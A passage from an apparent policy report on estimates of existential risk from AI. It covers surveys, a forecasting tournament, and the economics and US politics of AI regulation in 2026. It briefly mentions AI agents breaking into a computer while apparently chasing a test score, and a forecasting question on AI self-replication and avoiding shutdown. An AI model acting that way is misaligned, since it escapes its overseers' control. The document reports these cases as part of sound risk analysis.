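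Survey questions can influence the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks people have underestimated how robust the method is, perhaps partly because AI Impacts once described it too briefly.

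Wording affects forecasts of AI progress. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the automation of every occupation at 2098. The survey that Yudkowsky cited in 2017 had a similar gap. Answers about extinction varied less with wording. The pooled mean for three versions of the question was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone.

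Some surveys measure what people worry about most rather than how likely they think a disaster is. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fake videos, which are already common.

Even a survey's organisers can misdescribe its answers. FRI asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as the probability of that scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the report after readers objected. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so the expected share can differ greatly from the probability.

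A newer kind of survey asks AI models instead of people. In 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer matched the researchers' most recent median. This result adds little independent evidence, since the models probably learned from text that discusses the human surveys.

### Eight weeks of argument

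The 2022 tournament may have ended in stalemate because participants hadn't thought about AI for long enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was probably too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

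For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the participants' estimates aren't typical of experts or forecasters in general.

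For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

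The median risk estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% by the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the difference.

Both the sceptics and the concerned thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% and 88%, respectively), although people often assume that this is the main dispute. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass human abilities in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

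Modest differences in the probability given to each step can produce a large difference in the final estimate. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to happen. Someone who gives each a 75% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 24%, while someone who gives each a 25% chance arrives at about 0.1%. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument in general, while the concerned gave them more weight.

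The two groups started from different worldviews. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction is unlikely. The concerned participants compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which often drove less intelligent large animals extinct.

The two groups disagreed much less when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

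That difference of four centuries matters for whether societies can adapt. They will probably have time for many rounds of warnings, failed laws and better laws if the sceptics are right. But if the concerned are right, a pandemic agreement that takes five years could use up a quarter of the time available.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented this work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Such projects do sometimes change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them, and about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment to settle at least part of their dispute, which isn't possible when the dispute is about human extinction.

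### Evidence that would change people's minds

FRI asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

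The effect is so small partly because a dangerous finding would alarm both groups. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, thinks there is an even chance of such a finding, and would move to 30% if it came and 20% if it didn't. The finding would raise sceptics from 0.1% to 1%, as an earlier section mentioned, so the gap would grow from 24.9 points to 29. It would shrink, to about 20 points, only if researchers looked for the ability and didn't find it. The positive finding would bring the two estimates closer as a ratio, since the higher one would fall from 250 times the lower one to 30 times. Even so, a frightening demonstration probably wouldn't produce agreement on a number.

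The sceptics said theory rarely persuaded them, but demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. They were most interested in lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Evidence that persuades one group may therefore have little effect on the other. The near-term economic effects of AI, which dominate much public debate, weren't a strong crux for either group.

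Some of the evidence the sceptics asked for has since appeared. The Hugging Face intrusion is closer to the METR question than anything known in 2023. But OpenAI stopped its agents, so the incident didn't show that AI can avoid shutdown. Breaking into a computer is also not the same as running a lasting copy of oneself there. It is debatable whether the agents sought power, since they were apparently trying to do well on a test.

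Evidence about lethal technologies is also mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI has helped scientists design new viruses. Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models for biological weapons, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, but such attempts are evidence of users' intent, not of the models' capabilities. The series of major AI disasters mentioned in the first section had not happened by early December 2026, and it would have changed sceptics' views only slightly.

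Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a peer's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. But relying on peers could also make each group slow to react, because people who wait for their colleagues to become alarmed are in much the same position as the students in the smoky room.

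### Estimates that already assume a response

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. These three had become more hopeful about the response to AI risk, but hadn't learned that AI was less dangerous.

This makes a low estimate easy to misuse. A legislator might hear that experts put the risk at 5% and conclude that no regulation is needed, even though the experts gave that figure because they expected regulation. A commenter on Hanania's article called it invalid to infer from reassuring forecasts that governments needn't act.

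To see how much this can matter, let h be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if society did nothing more about it, and s the share of that risk that society's expected response removes. The estimate a person reports is:

h × (1 − s)

One person may believe AI is fairly safe, with h = 5% and s = 0. Another may believe it is very dangerous but governments will respond well, with h = 25% and s = 80%. Both report 5%. If the legislator cancels the response, the first person's estimate stays at 5% and the second person's rises to 25%.

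High estimates are also ambiguous. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe may think AI is extremely hard to control, or may only think that governments will respond slowly. If the warning leads to a response that prevents the catastrophe, people could later conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

Forecasters can avoid some of this by stating what they assume. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimated a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if no more safeguards were introduced. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Williams's 70% also assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both numbers estimate the risk under those assumptions rather than forecast what will happen, which makes them more useful than an ordinary estimate to someone deciding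 whether safeguards are needed.

FRI's 2026 panel gives further evidence that people's risk estimates account for how they expect society to respond. Experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid AI progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would lower the risk considerably by giving society a chance to adapt.

Comparing two conditional estimates can still mislead, because governments are more likely to regulate when AI is visibly dangerous. Suppose 20% of possible futures are dangerous, and governments regulate in 80% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the safe ones. In a dangerous future, regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 20%, and in a safe one there is no catastrophe either way. A forecaster who knew these figures would correctly give a 13% chance of catastrophe if governments regulate and about 3% if they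 don't. Regulation would look harmful even though it cuts the risk by more than half in dangerous futures. It would be better to ask people to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the law passes.

### Whether policy can rely on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of justifying such a probability. Insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, and they think that putting a number on a judgment gives it more authority than it deserves.

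They also doubt that a good record on other questions makes someone a good judge of extinction risk. Forecasters earn their reputations on elections, wars and prices, where results arrive soon and the probabilities are seldom tiny. Telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes many more cases. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent disasters. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the forecaster is right, and about 90% if the true risk of each is 0.1%. So even 100 results, which nobody has for human extinction, would be only weak evidence of a tenfold error.

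Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too cautious, superforecasters more so, which is a reason to discount the superforecasters' confidence that change will be slow. But the comparison covers only advances that did happen, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would do well on it. Accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of the harm it will do.

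Most of the questions in FRI's adversarial collaboration will have answers by 2030. By then it will be clearer which group understood the near future better, though FRI leaves open how much that should affect trust in their estimates for 2100. Experts are also deeply divided about events much less extreme than extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous hard math problems, by 2040. One quarter of experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

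People who use such probabilities have several answers to Narayanan and Kapoor. The simplest is that a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too low to justify action, whether or not an official writes down a number. Scott Alexander argues that probabilities for one-off events express a degree of belief more clearly than words such as "unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, seems to use them this way. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

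A decision may not depend on the exact number. One of FRI's sceptics thought the right response would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. If a measure is worth taking across the whole range of estimates, officials don't need to know who is right. How often this happens depends on how burdensome the measures are.

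Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies equally to low and high estimates. Anyone who dismisses an estimate of 20% as a guess should dismiss 0.1% for the same reason, and can't cite the lower number to show that AI is safe. They conclude that governments should prefer measures that make sense without an agreed probability, such as the resilience policies described earlier. This position is coherent, but it gives little help in deciding how much to spend on resilience.

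*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests expressing risk as two numbers instead of one. It uses the example of a six-sided die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Mathematicians call the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance rather than chance. An expert could similarly say that the evidence supports at least a 1% risk from AI and can't rule out 30%. Officials would see how little anyone knows, but they would still have to decide how to act when the risk could lie anywhere in that range.

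## How a risk estimate changes the value of regulation

A law that makes AI safer is worth its cost if that cost is less than the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause. People who disagree about the probability can therefore support the same cheap law, even if they can't agree on an expensive one.

### A rule that removes a tenth of the risk

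US agencies price safety using the value of a statistical life. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion.

Suppose a rule removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. The table uses the median estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

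| Starting risk | Reduction in percentage points | Benefit to the United States | Benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | $68 trillion | $200,000 |
| 0.12% | 0.012 | $0.4 trillion | $1,200 |

Both groups should support the rule if it costs less than $0.4 trillion. If it costs $5 trillion, only the concerned group should.

The calculation leaves out when the catastrophe would happen, although government analysts usually discount later benefits. If it were 40 years away, a discount rate of 3% a year would reduce the two benefits to about $21 trillion and $125 billion, and a rate of 7% would reduce them to $4.5 trillion and $27 billion. Discounting therefore lowers the range of costs over which the groups disagree, but the top of the range is still 167 times the bottom.

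The value of a statistical life is also less reliable for large risks. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks, often about 1 in 10,000. The sceptics' reduction of 0.012 percentage points is close to that size. The concerned group's reduction is 200 times the usual 1 in 10,000, and few people could pay the implied $200,000 for it, since average US output per person is about $85,000 a year. The $68 trillion therefore indicates that the risk deserves a very high priority, but it is not a sum anyone could spend.

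### What different measures might cost

Most published cost estimates cover relatively cheap measures, and even those are rough. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists the cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections as unknown but potentially significant. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation and omits the annual independent audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

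Another Californian bill, AB 1018, gives some idea of what audits might cost. It would require organisations that use AI on a large scale to have regular outside audits, and would let people appeal against harmful decisions. *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes California's estimate that its agencies might spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Audits of a few frontier developers would probably cost much less. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* says that AI rules could cost the whole economy billions, but warns that estimates of compliance costs are notoriously unreliable.

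The cost of licensing is harder to estimate because most of it would come from delayed or abandoned products. If a licensing system cost the United States 0.14% of its output every year for ten years, the total would be about $0.4 trillion. That is the most that the sceptics in the example should pay to reduce the risk by a tenth.

A long pause could cost far more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the delay meant giving up half a percentage point of annual economic growth for 14 years, the lost output would be about $18 trillion, starting from 2% growth and a $29 trillion economy. If AI would have raised growth to 10% a year, the loss would be about $420 trillion. Either loss could be smaller, because less advanced AI would still bring some of the benefits.

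The next table shows what share of the risk each measure must remove to be worth its cost. The costs are invented, undiscounted totals.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Share it must remove if the risk is 0.12% | Share it must remove if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Audits throughout the economy | $50 billion | 1.2% | 0.007% |
| Licensing | $300 billion | 7.4% | 0.04% |
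| Delay to 2040, modest effect on growth | $18 trillion | Impossible | 2.6% |
| Delay to 2040, very large effect on growth | $420 trillion | Impossible | 62% |

Reporting duties are easy to justify at either estimate, as long as they have any noticeable effect. If the risk is 0.12%, removing all of it is worth only about $4 trillion, which is less than any long delay on this list would cost. Even at 20%, the case for a long delay depends heavily on how much growth AI would bring.

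### How much risk to accept for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when the benefits of AI justify a risk of extinction. In his simpler model, AI increases consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth in consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Suppose AI brings 10% growth. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, and society should accept the risk. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which is more than the growth, and society should stop AI development immediately.

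At a 1% annual risk, society should stop once people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth brings only limited wellbeing, it can be best to stop after four and a half years. People would then be 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction would be 4%.

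Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and AI may also double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The first column is Jones's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, where 1 would be logarithmic utility.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled life expectancy |
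|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a large difference because avoiding ordinary deaths directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% in the middle row only to 7.1%. Someone who treated the concerned group's 20% risk estimate as a one-time gamble would refuse it in the lower two rows if AI brought only growth, but accept it in every row if AI also doubled life expectancy.

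These limits come from assumptions about human preferences, and Jones says he doesn't mean to settle whether to shut AI down. He leaves out investing in safety or waiting until the risk is lower, which is what most regulation is for. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists, including Jones, assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without asking what incentives it might have to help them.

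### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend to make AI safer. In his baseline, there is a single 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

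Under these assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8% every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He acknowledges that nobody showed this was the right amount.

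Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

The weakest assumption is about how much spending reduces the risk. Jones has no data on this, so he tries a wide range of values. In his baseline, eliminating a tenth of the risk costs about 3.2% of GDP a year for ten years, or roughly $9 trillion. That reduction would be worth $0.4 trillion to the sceptics in the first example and $68 trillion to the concerned group, so only the concerned group should support spending that much. If a law could achieve the same reduction for $50 billion, both groups should support it. Evidence on how well particular measures work could therefore help resolve the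 policy dispute even if nobody's risk estimate changed.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even higher figure. It finds that even if the risk is only about 1%, a planner acting for society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. This figure is for removing the risk completely, which no known policy can do.

### Testing a sceptic's claim

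One sceptic saw "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, and considered both "too damn high".

The simple calculation supports this for most of the measures above. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk that 60% of Americans die is worth about $2 trillion if that risk is 1% and $51 trillion if it is 25%. Reporting duties, audits and the assumed licensing system all cost much less than $2 trillion. A measure that cost $18 trillion, such as the cheaper version of the delay to 2040, would be justified only at the 25% risk.

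Jones's model treats spending more realistically because it accounts for giving up consumption becoming more painful as people have less of it. Solving his baseline equation gives a best share of about 48% of GDP for a 25% risk of extinction and 16% for a 1% risk, so multiplying the risk by 25 only triples the spending. At either level of risk, a government that spends almost nothing should begin by spending more. Shulman and Thornley put total spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. That figure is old, but 1% of US GDP would be nearly 3,000 times as much.

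The claim fails if the lower estimate is much below 1%. In Jones's baseline, the best amount to spend falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24%. The median sceptic estimated the risk at 0.12%, so under this model the sceptics as a group should spend nothing unless they knew of cheaper ways to reduce the risk. The difference between 0.1% and 1% can therefore matter more for policy than the difference between 1% and 25%.

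### A government budget for preventing catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley apply methods US agencies already use to a broader set of dangers. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% over the next century and about 1.85% over the next decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

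They propose a set of preventive measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit in three steps:

1. The lower risk saves 181,500 American lives on average.
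2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even with these cautious figures, and even if the government ignores deaths abroad. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

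The result depends on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a personal judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They find this plausible but don't try to prove it. With their other cautious figures, the measures would break even at a reduction of 0.062 percentage points.

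Most of the proposed budget would go to preventing pandemics. Only a small part, at most $10 billion, would go to AI safety and governance work, so the calculation is not directly an argument for regulating AI companies. But if each 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points.

### Why people with the same estimate disagree

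Two people who both see a 20% chance of catastrophe may still vote differently on the same bill. One may prefer to wait because they expect a timely warning. They may also disagree about almost every other factor in the calculation.

The value of a regulation depends on how much of the risk it removes. Someone who thinks a licensing law would remove half of a 20% risk would value it at $340 trillion, while someone who thinks it would remove a thousandth of that risk would value it at $0.7 trillion. Economic models can't settle how much a law would remove, but they show how much the details matter. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company during the 18 months in which its models progress from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 45% to serve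 customers and 5% for safety research. A regulator could make it move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, and customers would lose about two months of service. In this scenario, the change lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan assumes these starting risks, so the results illustrate what a rule might achieve but don't predict it.

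The value of a pause also depends on its timing. In the similar scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a one-month pause in capability research at the start would lower a 75% risk to about 72%. A pause after the sixteenth month would increase the risk, because a dangerous model would already be in use and little time would remain for new safety knowledge to help. The pattern could reverse if stronger models made safety research much more productive. A legislator who supports a pause in principle could therefore reasonably vote against a badly timed one.

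**What society would give up.** In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Without medical progress, everyone alive today will eventually die, so he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he recommends moving quickly at first and pausing briefly near the end.

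Jones assumes that AI could halve a yearly death rate of 1%. In the United States, that would prevent roughly 1.7 million deaths a year, worth $17 trillion at $10 million per life. The figure would be lower if analysts valued years of life instead of lives, since most people who die are old. But someone who expects AI to bring such medical progress will need a much larger reduction in risk to justify each year of delay than someone who expects only better software.

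In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says he finds this kind of argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom himself warned readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left out the perspective of reducing existential risk for its own sake, and that other important considerations would affect the best overall timing.

A national law reduces risk less if AI development moves abroad. Suppose a US law removes a tenth of the risk at home, but foreign developers take over the work and 60% of the removed risk returns. At a risk estimate of 0.12%, the law's benefit falls from $0.4 trillion to about $0.16 trillion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must be enforceable worldwide because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. It also warns that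 even a five-year pause might be too short. Someone who accepts this view of the danger but thinks such an agreement is impossible could still oppose a national pause.

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry that a licensing system would permanently expand the government's control over what people can build, publish and research. They want stronger justification for measures that precede demonstrated harm, burden people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal democratic procedures. They argue that nuclear controls didn't need rebuilding every few years, but that controls on digital technology might grow with each new invention. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid part of this problem by combining its proposed slowdown with a plan to spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios reports.

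Concentrated power could itself be a catastrophe. If a law lowers the chance of human extinction by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by the same amount, someone who considers the two equally bad would see no net benefit. That person could oppose the law even if they shared its supporters' estimate of AI risk.

**How much future generations count.** Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. If he adds an equal number of future people and values each of their lives at twice that of an average living American, optimal spending almost doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting many more generations can justify much greater spending at the same risk. In the first example, a sceptic who considered extinction 167 times as bad as the loss of everyone now alive would value the rule as highly as a concerned person who counted only people alive today.

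Giving more weight to the future can justify either more or less caution about AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, when AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the middle case. When AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the limit from about 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer.

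Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Doing so could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, a government might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents would restart civilisation after a disaster. Most voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much, because the most effective measures already pass it and later ones add less. If safer laboratories and better pathogen detection would each halve a 1% risk, the first one adopted removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

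## Why policy departs from expert estimates

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to test their most capable models for dangerous behaviour or to report when a model escaped their control. Yet when AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024.

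These facts are consistent because the right policy depends not only on the risk but also on what a law costs and how much of the risk it removes. The size of the gap therefore depends on whose estimates of risk and cost one uses. By the previous section's figures, even someone who puts the risk at 0.12% has reason to support a cheap reporting law, but only people with high estimates have reason to support a long pause.

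### What experts, the public and the law ask for

Surveys of AI researchers measure their worry much better than their policy preferences. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers broadly agreed that safety research deserved a higher priority but disagreed about whether slower AI progress would be better for humanity. The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers as a group want a pause.

People who sign public statements tend to ask for more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, organised a meeting that produced the Pro-Human Declaration. More than a million people have signed it, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. Its principles range from telling people when they are dealing with an AI to keeping AI under meaningful human control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the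 institute, wants developers to prove to someone who can refuse permission, before they build a system, that they can control it. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for a mechanism to slow down if necessary.

The public is worried too. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", the Associated Press reports. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter AI rules, writes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but he doesn't name the pollster. As he reports it, the question doesn't specify how much development would slow, and the word "keep" may suggest that such rules already exist.

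Binding law in the United States requires much less, and most of it comes from a few states. The main federal response to the incidents of 2026 was the voluntary White House accord. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

The European Union has gone further by imposing binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but fear of extinction was not the main reason for its AI Act. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written while the act was a draft, reports that the act's supporters considered discrimination a greater threat than extinction. The draft mostly sorted uses of AI by risk and banned a few, such as social scoring. A government can therefore regulate AI more strictly without accepting a higher estimate of existential risk.

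### Congress after the September warnings

Jacob Coxon published his warning on 8 September 2026, and within days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

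Republican leaders also saw no need for Congress to act. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. Johnson thought fears of extinction were overstated and said the companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could then make law.

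Several bills were already available. The table combines Roll Call's account with WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Bill or proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require public safety plans and outside assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
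| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require developers to keep a way of shutting models down; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Federal testing programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have the federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
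| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence |

The last of these is the only one that would stop companies from developing more capable AI in general, and the only one without a Republican among its main sponsors. The other four have support from both parties, but none had enough votes in September.

The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act was its effect on state law. The bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so some safety advocates opposed it. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision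 makes the bill more attractive to Democrats but removes the single national standard that technology companies most wanted from it.

The Associated Press reports that in early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The November election and the veto

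Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, counting independents who side with them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Mary Peltola wins U.S. Senate race in Alaska* (2026) and CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December they had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three still undecided.

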